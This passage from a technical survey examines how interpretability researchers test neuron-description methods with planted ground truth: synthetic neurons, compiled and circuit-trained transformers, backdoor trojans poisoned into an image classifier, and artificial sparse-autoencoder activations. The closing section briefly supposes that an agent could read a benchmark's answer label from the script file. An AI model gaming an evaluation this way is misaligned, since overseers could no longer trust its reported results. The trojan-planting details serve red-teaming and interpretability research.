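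Some conditions are also much easier to miss than others. "Bridge, sky" is on the list, and most photographs of bridges include sky. If 90% of them do, an agent that tries five random bridge photographs has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of seeing a response every time. The plain description "bridge" would be correct for nine out of ten of these photographs, so omitting "sky" would hardly lower a predictive score based on ordinary photographs. "Dog, leash" is a better test, because pictures of dogs without leashes are common.

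The rule also ignores how the two objects are related. A dog out for a walk on a leash satisfies it, but so does a dog asleep on a sofa under a leash hanging on the wall. Most people would write "dogs on leashes" after looking at the exemplars, but that is slightly narrower than the neuron's actual selectivity. Similarly, "water, blue" doesn't require the water to be blue. A muddy river with a blue boat on it should also activate that neuron.

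### Classifiers with a hidden preference

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* tests its agent, SAIA, on 130 simulated classifiers. Each one detects an object but gives it a lower score when a particular attribute is missing. These are whole classifiers rather than single neurons, and SAIA's instructions name the object, so it has to find only the attribute. But SAIA gets the original picture and a score with no highlighted region, so it has less help than MAIA in working out which part of the picture matters.

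Each classifier combines two detectors: Grounding DINO detects the object, and a second model detects the attribute. For most attributes, the second model is SigLIP, which scores how well an image matches a text such as "a red bus". For age and gender, it is FairFace, which estimates them from faces. If Grounding DINO finds no object, the classifier returns a low random score. If it finds the object and the second model finds the attribute, the classifier returns Grounding DINO's score unchanged. If it finds the object but the second model doesn't find the attribute, the classifier lowers that score by an amount that depends on α, a number between 0 and 1.

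The paper does not give a formula for the discount, and its descriptions of α conflict. It calls α a multiplication factor, which suggests multiplying the score by α, but it also states that a higher α means a stronger reliance on the attribute. Multiplying by α would instead make the reliance weaker as α increases. Elsewhere the paper calls 0.9 "harsh" and 0.5 "softer", and its appendix reports that accuracy drops only slightly for α up to 0.3 and collapses above 0.5. These descriptions and results fit multiplying by 1 − α. However, one line of the appendix labels α = 1.0 as "no discount", which fits multiplying by α, though the same appendix classes values above 0.5 as high to extreme discounts.

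The most likely formula, with *O*(*x*) for Grounding DINO's score on picture *x*, is therefore:

- object and attribute present: *O*(*x*)
- object present, attribute missing: (1 − α) × *O*(*x*)
- object missing: a low random number

Suppose a classifier prefers red buses, and Grounding DINO scores a blue bus at 0.8. With α = 0.9, the final score is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Multiplying by α instead would give 0.72, so the two readings describe very different classifiers. With α = 0.5, both give 0.4, so the paper's results at that setting don't depend on which reading is correct. Anyone who reuses the benchmark can find out which is correct by running an image of a blue bus through one such classifier at α = 0.9.

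The formula also makes a weaker preference harder to detect. With α = 0.5, a clear picture of a blue bus with a detector score of 0.9 gets 0.45, while a red bus in fog might get only 0.35, so the blue bus ranks higher even though the preference is for red. If the detector keeps only scores of at least 0.3, as in MAIA's neurons, every red bus gets at least 0.3 and every blue bus gets at most 1 − α, so the two ranges stop overlapping once α exceeds 0.7. At α = 0.9, a blue bus gets at most 0.1 and may be hard to distinguish from a picture with no bus.

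Setting α = 0 gives an ordinary bus detector with no preference for red. Setting α = 1 gives a score of zero for any bus that isn't red, which is almost the same as a conditional neuron. With values in between, a builder can weaken the response to buses that aren't red without reducing it to zero.

The paper lists its classifiers in the appendix, where they fall into four groups:

| Group | Attributes | Classifiers listed | Example |
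|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 5 colours, 2 materials | 31 | Bus, preferably red |
| Context | 6 settings, 1 group of assorted states | 40 | Vase, preferably with flowers |
| Demographic | female, male, young, old | 30 | Apron, preferably worn by a woman |
| Counterfactual demographic | the same four, reversed | 30 | Apron, preferably worn by a man |

The attributes add up to the 18 kinds stated in the paper, but the classifiers add up to 131 rather than the stated 130.

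The last two groups form pairs, with each demographic classifier matched to a reversed one that has the same object and the opposite preference. This guards against guessing, because an agent that relied on stereotypes without running any experiments could get all 30 demographic classifiers right but would then get all 30 reversed ones wrong. The colour classifiers also guard against guessing, since the same five objects (bus, umbrella, tie, kite and frisbee) each appear in five colours. An agent can't infer a classifier's preferred colour from knowing that it is for buses.

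Besides guessing, the image generator's bias also makes some pairs harder than others. The paper notes that the prompt "a person wearing a tie" almost always produces a man. If the classifier gives the full score to ties on men, nearly all the generated pictures get it, and an agent may not notice that gender matters. If it gives the full score to ties on women, most of the pictures get a discounted score, and the agent has to prompt for a woman specifically to find out why.

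The second detector can also make errors. SigLIP scores the whole picture, so a blue bus beside a red car might match "a red bus" well enough to avoid the discount. FairFace relies on detecting a face, so it may miss a woman in an apron who has her back to the camera. It could also accept a woman standing next to an apron on a hook. In each case the classifier's output doesn't match its label, so a careful agent might report a real pattern and be marked wrong.

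Another ten classifiers depend on two attributes each. The paper uses five combinations, such as a bench with the attributes "wooden" and "on a beach", and builds two versions of each. One version requires both attributes for a high score, and the other requires at least one. If a missing requirement brings a single discount with α = 0.5, a bench that the detector scores at 0.8 gets these results:

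| Bench | Both required | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Wooden, on a beach | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Wooden, in a park | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Metal, on a beach | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Metal, in a park | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Wooden benches on beaches get the full score from both versions, so the tester needs to try a wooden bench elsewhere or a metal one on a beach to tell the versions apart. In the "either" version, having both attributes doesn't reduce the score, but having both concepts does in MAIA's polysemantic neurons. Because "or" can describe different functions in different benchmarks, a tester who combines their results should check the rule behind each.

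### Concepts that detectors can't represent

Both benchmarks can only use concepts that a detector can find from a text description. Rott Shaham and colleagues name two kinds of learned neuron that this excludes. Some carry out low-level operations such as edge detection. Others respond to a visual similarity between different things, such as the spoke-like pattern shared by flower petals and bicycle tyres.

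An edge here is a boundary between light and dark. Almost every picture contains thousands of edges, and they aren't objects that a detector can put in a box. Given the prompt "edge", Grounding DINO might return the edge of a table or nothing. The synthetic neurons therefore don't include edge detectors, although the first layer of an image network usually contains many. Rott Shaham and colleagues took 10 of their 100 learned neurons in ResNet-152, an image classifier, from its first layer.

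Edge neurons are easy to build without a detector, and so without detector error, because a builder can write the calculation directly. For each three neighbouring pixels in a row, the neuron multiplies the brightness of the left one by −1, the middle one by 0 and the right one by 1, then adds the results. Brightnesses of 20, 20 and 200 give 180, while 20, 20 and 20 give 0. The neuron outputs the largest value over the whole picture, and its exact label is "vertical edges that are darker on the left".

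Radial patterns are harder because there is no equally simple formula for them. The detector can find some patterns, including "stripes", "spiral" and "circle", which are all on MAIA's list. Joining two objects to build a neuron for "flower or wheel" would not capture radial patterns. The neuron would respond to a tulip seen from the side, which has no visible spokes, and would miss a slice of lemon or an open umbrella seen from above. A method that described it as "radial patterns" would be wrong about the synthetic neuron, even though the same description would be right for the learned neuron it was supposed to imitate.

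Rott Shaham and colleagues suggest that a single model that produces masks directly from text might handle richer labels than Grounding DINO and SAM do together. A builder could also train a small classifier on pictures with and without radial patterns. But the classifier might learn to respond to round outlines instead, so the builder would have to test whether it matches its label.

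## Using units inside a network whose concept is known

A synthetic neuron gets no input from earlier neurons, and no later layer uses its activation, so a tester can't study its role in a network as they could with a neuron in a trained network. For instance, *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* reports on a neuron in ResNet-50, an image classifier, that responds mainly to cats' eyes. Switching it off lowered the classifier's accuracy mostly on types of cat.

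To test descriptions in this setting, researchers need a network with a planted neuron, a unit whose concept they know because training or construction put it there. They may know which inputs raise the unit's activation or how that activation affects the network's output, but few ways of planting a neuron make both certain.

### Output units of a classifier

An image classifier picks the class whose output neuron has the highest activation. *CLIP-Dissect* first proposed using the class names as ground-truth labels for these neurons. It ran several description methods on the output neurons of a ResNet-50 trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, then compared each description with the name of its neuron's class.

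The measure is the cosine of the angle between the two texts' embeddings, and it equals 1 for identical texts. The paper reports this similarity for two embedding models, CLIP's text encoder and a sentence encoder called mpnet.

| Method | Words it could choose from | Similarity (CLIP) | Similarity (mpnet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | Broden's labels | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| MILAN | Any phrase | 0.71 | 0.28 |
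| *CLIP-Dissect* | 20,000 common English words | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| *CLIP-Dissect* | The 1,000 class names | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The last two rows differ only in their list of words. With the class names on the list, the method picked the exact name for 95% of the neurons, but this turns the test into multiple choice, and nobody has such a list for a hidden neuron. A fairer comparison gives every method the same list. On a network trained to recognise places, where both methods chose from Broden's labels, *CLIP-Dissect* named 58% of neurons correctly and Network Dissection 44%. These figures cover only the 267 of 365 neurons whose class name is in Broden.

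Accuracy also depends on which pictures the method uses. When *CLIP-Dissect* used CIFAR-100, a set of small images that includes no dogs, accuracy on the ImageNet neurons fell from 95% to 46%. It still named the right breed for 46 of the 118 dog-breed neurons, apparently because CLIP can identify which pictures of other things look most like a given breed. A correct name therefore doesn't prove that the pictures included any example of what the neuron responds to.

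In 2026, *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* repeated the test with newer methods. Choosing from 3,000 common words, its own method scored 0.791 on the CLIP measure and CLIP-Dissect scored 0.787. With Broden's labels, its method scored 0.785 and CLIP-Dissect scored 0.794. These gaps are much smaller than the gap between the two papers. CLIP-Dissect scored 0.746 in the original paper, about 0.04 lower than in the later one, with the same network type, pictures and size of word list. The test on output neurons therefore barely distinguishes these two methods, and scores from different papers aren't safe to compare.

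The gap is much wider in the layer before the output. For this layer, the paper generates pictures from each description and measures the share that push the neuron into the top 1% of its usual activations. The new method averaged 86% and CLIP-Dissect averaged 58%. However, the new method's result is inflated because it discards descriptions that score below its initial average and then recomputes the average. Without this verification step, it scored 73%.

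A class name also describes only what the neuron was supposed to learn. A neuron for the class "boat" is trained to activate more on pictures labelled "boat" and less on others. If 95% of the boat pictures show water and few other pictures do, a neuron that responds to water will be right nearly every time. A tester can check by comparing its activation on a picture of a boat on a trailer with its activation on a picture of an empty lake. If the lake gets the higher activation, "water" is the better description, but a comparison with the class name will mark it wrong. The X-ray neuron imagined by Yan and colleagues has the same problem, because it responds to hospital markings instead of lung opacity.

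The neuron's effect on the output is still certain. Its activation is the network's score for "boat", so raising it makes that answer more likely, regardless of which pictures raise it in practice.

Labelling each neuron in the last hidden layer with the class it feeds most strongly would be unreliable. *CLIP-Dissect* found that neurons joined by larger weights tend to have more similar concepts, but over all two million connections in the last layer, the correlation between weight and similarity was only 0.12, so weight accounts for about 1.4% of the variation in similarity. Among the 50,000 largest weights, it accounts for about 7%.

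### Networks compiled from a program

A builder can instead write the network's weights directly. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, present a compiler that turns a short program into a working transformer, the type of network used in language models. Their main example computes what share of the tokens so far are the letter "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
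frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line gives 1 for every "x" and 0 for every other token. For each position, the second line selects that position and all earlier ones. The third averages the values of `is_x` over the selected positions.

Tracr turns the first line into a layer that works as a lookup table on each token separately, and the other two lines into an attention head. For each token, the model keeps a list of 14 numbers, called the residual stream, that every layer can read and add to. Twelve encode the input, and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. Each of these two has one value per token, so a tester can treat it as a neuron.

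For the input "xacx", the compiled model computes the values in the first two rows below. The last two rows show what the program predicts if a tester changes `is_x` to 1 on the "a".

| | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `frac_prevs` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| `is_x`, changed on "a" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| `frac_prevs` after the change | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

For `is_x`, the tester knows both which input activates the unit and what causal role the unit plays. The label "the token is x" has no exceptions, and the unit's only function is to supply the values that the attention head averages.

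The other unit, `frac_prevs`, is a harder test for a description method. Its activation reaches 1 only where every token so far is "x", so all of its top exemplars are "x" tokens, and a method that uses only those exemplars may describe the unit as detecting the letter x. But in "xacx", the activation is 1/2 on both the "a" and the final "x". The method would have to include intermediate activations like these to detect that earlier tokens count too.

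The range of concepts is narrow because the programs work with tokens and their positions. The lookup table can hold any list of tokens, so a builder should be able to compile a neuron for "car, bus or motorcycle". But the neuron would respond only to the words on the list, so it would output zero for "lorry" if the builder forgot to include it.

Compiled weights also look different from learned ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most weights and activations in a Tracr model are zero. Each variable also has a place in the residual stream that no other variable uses in any layer. Learned networks are thought to have more features than dimensions, so their features overlap, which researchers call superposition. In a compiled model, a tool can find `is_x` by looking at individual numbers. Lindner and colleagues warn that tools may exploit such conveniences,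 and they regard success on compiled models as a minimum requirement.

They also tried to make the models more realistic by compressing the residual stream. They kept the compiled layers fixed and trained a single matrix that maps the 14 numbers to fewer. The model for counting "x" worked as well with 6 numbers as with 14. With 8, it mostly represented `is_x` and `frac_prevs` separately and dropped the inputs for "a", "b" and "c", which the task doesn't need.

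However, compression can change how the model computes its answer. A compressed model that sorts numbers was almost always right, but its layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original. The original stores each number's target position as a row of zeros with a single 1 in the right place, while the compressed model seems to use one number that grows with the position. A neuron labeled "belongs in third place" would therefore exist in the original but not in the compressed model. Compression makes the model more realistic, but the builder can no longer be sure the labels are right without checking them.

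### Networks trained to follow a circuit

Gupta and colleagues keep the program but set the weights by training. Their benchmark has 86 small transformers, each trained to carry out a known circuit, a set of parts that together perform a task. Of these circuits, 85 come from Tracr programs, and the other is a simplified version of one that earlier researchers described in GPT-2.

The training relies on swapping activations between inputs. Suppose the program above runs on "xacx" but takes its `is_x` values from "axxa", which gives 0, 1, 1, 0. The program then returns 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2. The builder chooses part of the new network to stand for `is_x`, makes the same swap there, and trains the network until its output matches the program's.

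This doesn't stop other parts of the network from doing some of the work. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a network that should compute 3*x* + 2 in one of its three nodes. It can pass the swap test while the two other nodes still affect the answer. They therefore also swap activations in the parts that have no role in the program, and penalise any change in the output. The quantity that training minimises is

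total loss = ordinary error + error after swaps in the circuit + *w* × error after swaps outside it

where *w* is between 0.4 and 10, depending on the task. For their 16 main models, they continued until the network passed both swap tests every time on held-out inputs. In networks trained without the last term, parts outside the circuit still changed the output.

This training fixes the causal role of whole attention heads and layers. It might establish that a certain layer computes `is_x`, but any number of the layer's neurons may share that computation, so the tester can label the layer but not a neuron in it. Gupta and colleagues consider the benchmark unsuitable for evaluating descriptions in words. They suggest training future networks to match the program at a finer level than heads, which would bring the method closer to planting single neurons.

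Even the roles of the larger parts are certain only for inputs like those in training. The parts outside the circuit stay constant on such inputs but may vary on others. These parts also affected the output when Gupta and colleagues set their activations to zero instead of swapping them. This could mean that the circuits aren't entirely correct, although many researchers distrust zeroing because it can put a network in a state that no input produces.

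In one plotted layer, the weights had nearly the same distribution as those of an ordinarily trained network. But the networks are tiny and perform one task each. Their gradients, which measure how the output would respond to small changes inside the network, are also unusually small. This is perhaps because training continued until the test results were perfect. The small gradients may be why several circuit-finding methods that rely on them did badly on the benchmark. A tester could mistake such a quirk of the planted network for a weakness of the method.

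### Trojans

A trojan is a flaw deliberately trained into a network so that a chosen input feature, the trigger, leads to a chosen wrong answer. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50 and tested whether interpretability tools could help people find the triggers.

They changed a small part of ImageNet's training data and trained the network on it for two more passes. For a patch trojan, they pasted a small image into one picture in 3,000 and changed the picture's label. For a style trojan, they redrew pictures in a certain texture. For a natural-feature trojan, they left the pictures unaltered and relabelled about one in 1,500, choosing ones in which a detector had found a certain object. Here are two trojans of each type, with the share of held-out pictures on which the trigger worked.

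| Type | Trigger | Works on | Wrong answer | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Smiley emoji | Any picture | Bullfrog | 95.8% |
| Patch | Green star | Wallets | Orangutan | 98.0% |
| Style | Elephant skin | Any picture | Ice cream | 100% |
| Style | Wood grain | Ladles | Capuchin | 82.0% |
| Natural feature | Fork | Any picture | Cicada | 30.8% |
| Natural feature | Donut | Any picture | Spoonbill | 42.8% |

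The green star resembles the condition in a conditional neuron, since it should make the network answer "orangutan" only on pictures of wallets. To teach the network this restriction, Casper and colleagues also added the star to an equal number of other pictures and kept their correct labels. Together, the trojans lowered the network's accuracy on clean pictures by 2.9 percentage points.

The first test covered 16 saliency tools, which highlight the parts of a picture that most influenced the network's answer. Each tool received a picture that already contained a patch trigger and only had to highlight the patch. Most struggled to beat a simple edge detector, which does not use the network.

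Casper and colleagues then tried seven tools that generate pictures from scratch to push the network towards a given answer, and measured how much these pictures helped people identify the trigger. This task is harder because the tools have no pictures containing the trigger to work from. They conclude that these tools achieve more with less information but could still be much better. The best tool on average adjusts the internal settings of an image generator to produce patches that fool the network, and Casper and colleagues built two new variants of it.

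None of these tools writes descriptions, but a tester could use the same network to evaluate methods that do. The trojan in effect makes the output neuron for "cicada" polysemantic. The neuron responds to forks as well as cicadas, so a complete description would have to mention both. A method that uses only exemplars might well find the forks, since ordinary pictures contain them. It could not find the smiley emoji patch that activates the "bullfrog" neuron unless the image collection included something similar.

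The tester knows that the trigger tends to produce the wrong answer, but not which hidden neurons are responsible. To find candidates, Casper and colleagues double the activation of each neuron in the second-to-last layer in turn, then pick the ten that most raise the network's output for the target class. Some of those neurons may simply respond to real cicadas, so a tester would still have to check each one on pictures of forks.

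The low success rates of the natural features make the neuron harder to label. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training pictures and at most 1,300 per class, so relabelling one in 1,500 would make forks roughly 40% of the pictures labelled "cicada". Yet the network labelled only 31% of held-out fork pictures "cicada". The neuron may respond only to certain forks, or it may respond to most of them while another class has a higher activation. The success rate can't distinguish these cases, because it counts only the network's final answer. A tester should record the neuron's activation on pictures of forks before writing the label.

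Trojans may also be easier to find than ordinary flaws, because networks tend to learn them especially strongly. The natural-feature trojans are probably the closest to ordinary flaws. Casper and colleagues compare the link between forks and cicadas with the link between forks and food, which any network trained on ImageNet will learn.

### Artificial activations for sparse autoencoders

Many descriptions now cover sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons. These descriptions can also be wrong because the autoencoder split the activations incorrectly. A circuit benchmark could in principle reveal this error, but Gupta and colleagues left sparse autoencoders out of theirs because the benchmark's small networks have too few features for a meaningful test.

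A tester can avoid the need for a network by generating the activations. The usual model gives each feature *i* a direction **d**ᵢ and a strength *s*ᵢ, which is zero for most inputs. The activations of the whole layer are then

**a** = Σᵢ *s*ᵢ **d**ᵢ

The autoencoder receives only **a**, and the tester compares the features it finds with the true directions and strengths. If there are more features than dimensions, their directions cannot all be perpendicular. For example, three features can share two dimensions with their directions 120° apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only the first is active, at strength 1, the layer's activations are (1, 0). Taking the dot product of these activations with each direction gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting negative values to zero recovers the correct strengths. When the first two are active at strength 1, the same procedure gives 0.5,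 0.5 and −1, so it identifies the right features but halves their strengths. When all three are active at strength 1, they cancel out, and the activations are (0, 0), the same as when no feature is active.

Features that occur together create a different difficulty. Suppose "dog" is active on 100 inputs and "leash" on 40 of those. An autoencoder that keeps the two separate uses 140 feature activations, while one that learns "dog without a leash" and "dog with a leash" uses only 100. Training encourages the autoencoder to use few activations, so it may learn the second pair. A description method could then describe both features perfectly, but "dog without a leash" would still be wrong about the original data. With a real network, nobody could tell whether the split came from the network or the autoencoder.

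Here the tester knows exactly when each feature is active, but the features have no causal role because there is no later layer. They also have no meaning unless the tester links them to texts or pictures, so the data can test the autoencoder but not the descriptions. Yan and colleagues compare similarity measures on simpler artificial data, in which a neuron is either on or off and a concept is either present or absent. Those data contain no overlapping features for an autoencoder to separate.

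The results also depend on whether real features combine as the formula assumes. Gupta and colleagues cite evidence that some features in language models are circular, so a single direction can't represent them. The compressed models of Lindner and colleagues are a useful intermediate step. Their features are known and overlap, but they come from a program that computes something, and training determines how they overlap.

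Output units and trojans are the most practical choices for testing descriptions of single neurons, because they involve ordinary pictures and concepts that people have words for. Compiled models are better when the label has to be certain.

| Route | Certainty of the label | Realism | Cost | Range of concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output units | Effect on the answer is certain; the class name is only the intended input | High, but limited to the last layer | Almost none with an existing classifier | Names of classes |
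| Compiled programs | Input and causal role both certain, unless compression changes them | Low: mostly zero weights and no overlapping features | A short program; compression takes 1 to 4 hours on two processor cores | Rules about tokens and positions |
| Networks trained to follow a circuit | Causal role certain for whole heads and layers, on inputs like those in training | Natural-looking weights in tiny networks with one task | Usually 1 to 8 hours on one graphics card, or a free download | Steps in small programs |
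| Trojans | Link from trigger to answer measured, with success from 31% to 100%; hidden neurons unknown | A full-size classifier with an unusually strong link | Two further passes over the training data | Objects, patches and textures |
| Artificial activations | Exact for when each feature is active; no causal role | Depends on how real features combine | Very low | Any number of features, but without meanings |

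## Checking a test neuron before using it

The builder of a synthetic neuron knows its label for certain, but the neuron's behaviour matches that label only as well as the underlying model detects the concept. A "hiking" neuron that runs on a language model responds to whatever that model classifies as hiking, and a "frog" neuron responds to whatever its detector classifies as a frog. Only neurons that compute their label directly, such as one that uses a formula for vertical edges, avoid this problem.

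Random and systematic errors in the detector affect scores differently. If the detector misses one frog in ten at random, even a perfect description will sometimes predict the wrong activation, and every method's score falls a little. If it regularly accepts toads, "frogs and toads" describes the neuron better than the label "frogs" does, and a method that gives the more accurate description loses marks. To find systematic errors, someone has to look at which inputs the detector got wrong, not just count them.

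### What builders have checked

For each of FIND's 140 single concepts, Schwettmann and colleagues collected ten related words from people, such as "humidity", "temperature" and "atmosphere" for "climate". They ran these through the neuron along with ten distractors, which are words that people had given for other concepts. The related words had an average activation of 0.85 and the distractors 0.08. Those averages hide large differences between neurons:

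| Concept | Related words | Distractors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musical instruments | 0.997 | 0.042 | 0.955 |
| Road transport | 0.787 | 0.027 | 0.760 |
| Art | 0.991 | 0.457 | 0.534 |
| Hiking | 0.384 | 0.018 | 0.366 |
| Proteins | 0.399 | 0.072 | 0.327 |
| The relationship of an element to its class | 0.893 | 0.708 | 0.185 |

The "hiking" neuron responds weakly to distractors, but also to many of its own words. Because Vicuna's activations tend to be close to 0 or 1, an average of 0.38 probably means that about six of the ten words got activations near 0. People may have given loosely related words like "boots", or Vicuna may apply the concept of hiking too narrowly. A builder could find out by reading the ten words next to their activations. The last neuron in the table has the opposite problem of responding to most words, whatever their topic. A method that described it as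 responding to "almost anything" would be nearly correct but would get no credit.

A working neuron can still have a high average activation for distractors. The distractors come at random from the other concepts, which include sculpture, poetry and theatre, so some of the words that activate the "art" neuron really are about art. Random distractors also make the check easy to pass. Low activation for "humidity" is weak evidence that a "road transport" neuron works, so a builder should also choose by hand some related words that fall just outside the concept, such as "ferry" or "railway".

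The paper's table leaves out the 60 neurons that combine two concepts. Vicuna's prompt for these neurons has an instruction to return only 1 if the input is related to the first concept, then the same instruction for the second. Vicuna might follow one instruction more reliably than the other, so the builder should test each concept's words separately.

Schwettmann and colleagues tested Vicuna on ten inputs for each relation function, such as country to capital, and found that it answered 91.2% correctly on average. If every function had that accuracy, an agent that tried ten countries would see at least one wrong answer about 60% of the time (1 − 0.912¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). It could easily mistake the error for a deliberate exception.

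Singh and colleagues wrote five phrases by hand for each key phrase and ran them through all their neurons. They report that the neurons respond more strongly to their own phrases than to other neurons' phrases, but they give no error rate. Their chart rescales each neuron's results with a softmax, which depends only on the differences between values. A neuron that averaged 0.9 on its own phrases and 0.7 on all others would look the same as one that averaged 0.3 and 0.1. The chart can show that a neuron responds most strongly to its own phrases, but not whether its activations are high or low overall.

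Checking a neuron against its key phrase also can't show what the phrase leaves out. The phrase "bad grammar" would probably activate the "ungrammatical" neuron even if sentences with bad grammar did not.

For MAIA's image neurons, Rott Shaham and colleagues checked by hand that the detector and SAM could consistently outline every concept. They don't say how many pictures they used or how often the models failed. Outlining dogs in clear pictures shows that a "dog" neuron can respond to dogs, but not how often it misses one or responds to a wolf. The check also wouldn't reveal a mismatch caused by the builder's own rule, such as averaging the two activations of an "A or B" neuron.

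Testing a neuron on only a few inputs can fail to reveal a high error rate. If a neuron responds correctly to all ten related inputs, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%, because a neuron with that rate would pass about one time in twenty (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). To lower that limit to 5%, a builder needs about 60 related inputs without a miss, and as many unrelated ones to limit false responses.

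### The ceiling

Once a builder knows that a neuron makes errors, the next step is to measure how much they lower the score of a perfect description. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* scores the ground-truth description of each simulated classifier as if a method had written it, which gives a ceiling for the methods' scores. The paper plots one ceiling for strong preferences and another for weak ones, and the scores of its agent, SAIA, approach them over several rounds.

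In an example with invented error rates, the builder of a "dog" neuron tests it on 50 pictures with dogs and 50 without. The neuron misses 6 of the dogs and responds to 6 of the other pictures, perhaps of wolves and soft toys. The label "dog" therefore predicts 88 of the 100 responses, so a perfect description scores 0.88. If a method scores 0.80, only 8 of the 20 points it lacks are due to the method, and the other 12 are due to the neuron's errors.

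Guessing would score 0.50, so the method has covered 0.30 of the 0.38 between guessing and the ceiling, or 79%. Measured against a perfect score of 1.00 instead of the ceiling, it would seem to have covered 60%.

The tester can also estimate how well the description matches the label itself. Suppose the two agree on a share *a* of the pictures, and the description's mistakes are unrelated to the neuron's. Then

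expected score = 0.88*a* + 0.12(1 − *a*)

The second term covers pictures where the description and the neuron both disagree with the label, so the prediction is right by accident. A score of 0.80 gives *a* ≈ 0.89. Under this formula, a neuron's errors also bring the methods' scores closer together. If two descriptions agree with the label on 90% and 70% of pictures, their expected scores are 0.80 and 0.65, so a 20-point gap shrinks to 15.

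Ceilings like this are realistic for FIND's neurons. If every activation were 0 or 1, a label's predictive score on equal numbers of related words and distractors would be 0.5 plus half the difference in the table above. That gives 0.98 for musical instruments, 0.88 for road transport, 0.68 for hiking and 0.59 for the relationship of an element to its class. A score of 0.65 would be close to the maximum for the "hiking" neuron but poor for the "musical instruments" neuron, so a tester should compute a ceiling for each neuron as well as an average.

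A ceiling measured on one neuron is imprecise, though, because SAIA's score uses only 20 generated pictures per classifier. If the true ceiling is 0.88, the standard error is about 0.07, so the gap between 0.80 and 0.88 could easily be chance. Averaging over 130 classifiers reduces the standard error to less than 0.01.

The ceiling also depends on every other part of the test. If the image generator draws a blue bus when asked for a red one, the label loses a point even though the classifier behaved correctly. A description can also score above the ceiling. "Red double-decker buses on empty streets" is narrower than the label "red buses", but it may produce clearer pictures that the classifier scores more consistently. Or the description may reflect a systematic error that the label doesn't mention. A score well above the ceiling is a good reason to check the neuron again.

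When a judge scores the descriptions, the highest achievable score also depends on the judge. In FIND, the judge reads a description of a concept neuron and picks which of three words fits it. When Schwettmann and colleagues gave several judges the true descriptions, a version of Vicuna fine-tuned for the task chose correctly 98.1% of the time, GPT-4 96.4% and GPT-3.5 95.5%. Ordinary Vicuna scored 39.0%, compared with 33% for guessing. The judge isn't given the neuron's activations for the words, so even a score of 98% doesn't show that the "hiking" neuron responds to hiking.

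### When one model plays several parts

A test can have accurate neurons and a high ceiling and still favour one method over another. This could happen if the same model, or a close relative, fills more than one of the roles of neuron, describer and judge. If the neuron and the describer apply the same narrow definition of hiking, the describer can guess which words will work. If the neuron and the judge do, the judge may accept a description that most people would reject.

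FIND has two overlaps of this kind. Its concept neurons run on version 1.1 of Vicuna-13B, and Schwettmann and colleagues fine-tuned their judge from the same version. They trained it on about 30,000 examples based on true descriptions of FIND's own functions, so its 98.1% score may not carry over to a neuron with a new label. GPT-4 wrote those true descriptions after reading each function's code and was also one of the describers under test. The paper documents both overlaps, but any effect on the results is only an inference. For example, the judge may have become better at reading GPT-4's phrasing than other models' phrasing.

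There is some evidence that the judge doesn't favor GPT-4. On a sample of GPT-4's descriptions of concept neurons, people gave an average score of 0.71 and the judge gave 0.66. But the comparison didn't include other describers, so it can't show whether the judge treats all describers alike.

SAIA's procedure overlaps with the evaluation in a different way. After each round, SAIA generates pictures from its own conclusion, checks whether the classifier scores them as expected, and tries again if it doesn't. The final predictive score works in nearly the same way, and the paper states that the two procedures are similar. SAIA can therefore keep improving its answer on something close to the final test, which a method that only reads exemplars can't do. It is unknown how much SAIA gains from this. The paper also uses GPT-4 to compare descriptions directly with the label, which is a partial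 safeguard because SAIA has no access to that comparison.

To check for such effects, a tester can replace one model at a time and see whether the methods keep the same ranking. Singh and colleagues did part of this. Their neurons run on Instructor, and GPT-3 normally helps write and select the descriptions. Replacing GPT-3 with LLaMA-2 in either task lowered accuracy by only one to three percentage points. For FIND, replacing the neuron's model would be most useful. If method A beats method B on neurons built with Vicuna but loses on neurons with the same labels built with an unrelated model, A's lead probably depended on Vicuna. Absolute scores may change anyway because the new neurons have different ceilings.

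### Concepts that suit the detector

Leaving out concepts that the detector can't find may also help some methods more than others, although this is an inference. For example, a method that picks words with CLIP should easily name the attributes that SigLIP detects in SAIA's classifiers, because both models learned to match pictures with text.

The source of the labels can also matter. The labels for MAIA's synthetic neurons come from MILANNOTATIONS, the dataset MILAN was trained on, and this shared vocabulary may have given MILAN an advantage. Human judges still preferred MAIA's descriptions to MILAN's, so any advantage was too small to change the result.

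A builder can expose this bias by recording every rejected concept and the reason. For some of these concepts, people can supply the activations instead of the detector. They might mark 200 pictures for whether they show a radial pattern, and the marked pictures can then serve as exemplars for any method that uses a fixed set. If the methods rank differently on these concepts than on the detector's, the original selection was not neutral. An agent that generates its own pictures would need a person to mark each one, which is slow but feasible for a few neurons.

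### Leaks and memorised answers

A method may also find the label without studying the neuron. Each function in FIND is a separate Python script, and the example that Schwettmann and colleagues print contains the line `concept = 'works of fiction'`. In their experiments, the agent had a single command for running the script, and one published session shows a neutral file name. A newer agent with ordinary access to a computer could open the file and read the label, though it is an inference that one would.

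Names and instructions can give away part of the answer. For example, the "or" in the released code for MAIA's neurons would reveal to an agent that it should look for two concepts. SAIA's prompt suggests looking for contextual and demographic biases, including gender and age, which match three of the benchmark's four groups of attributes. Comparing SAIA with a method that doesn't get the same hints would be unfair.

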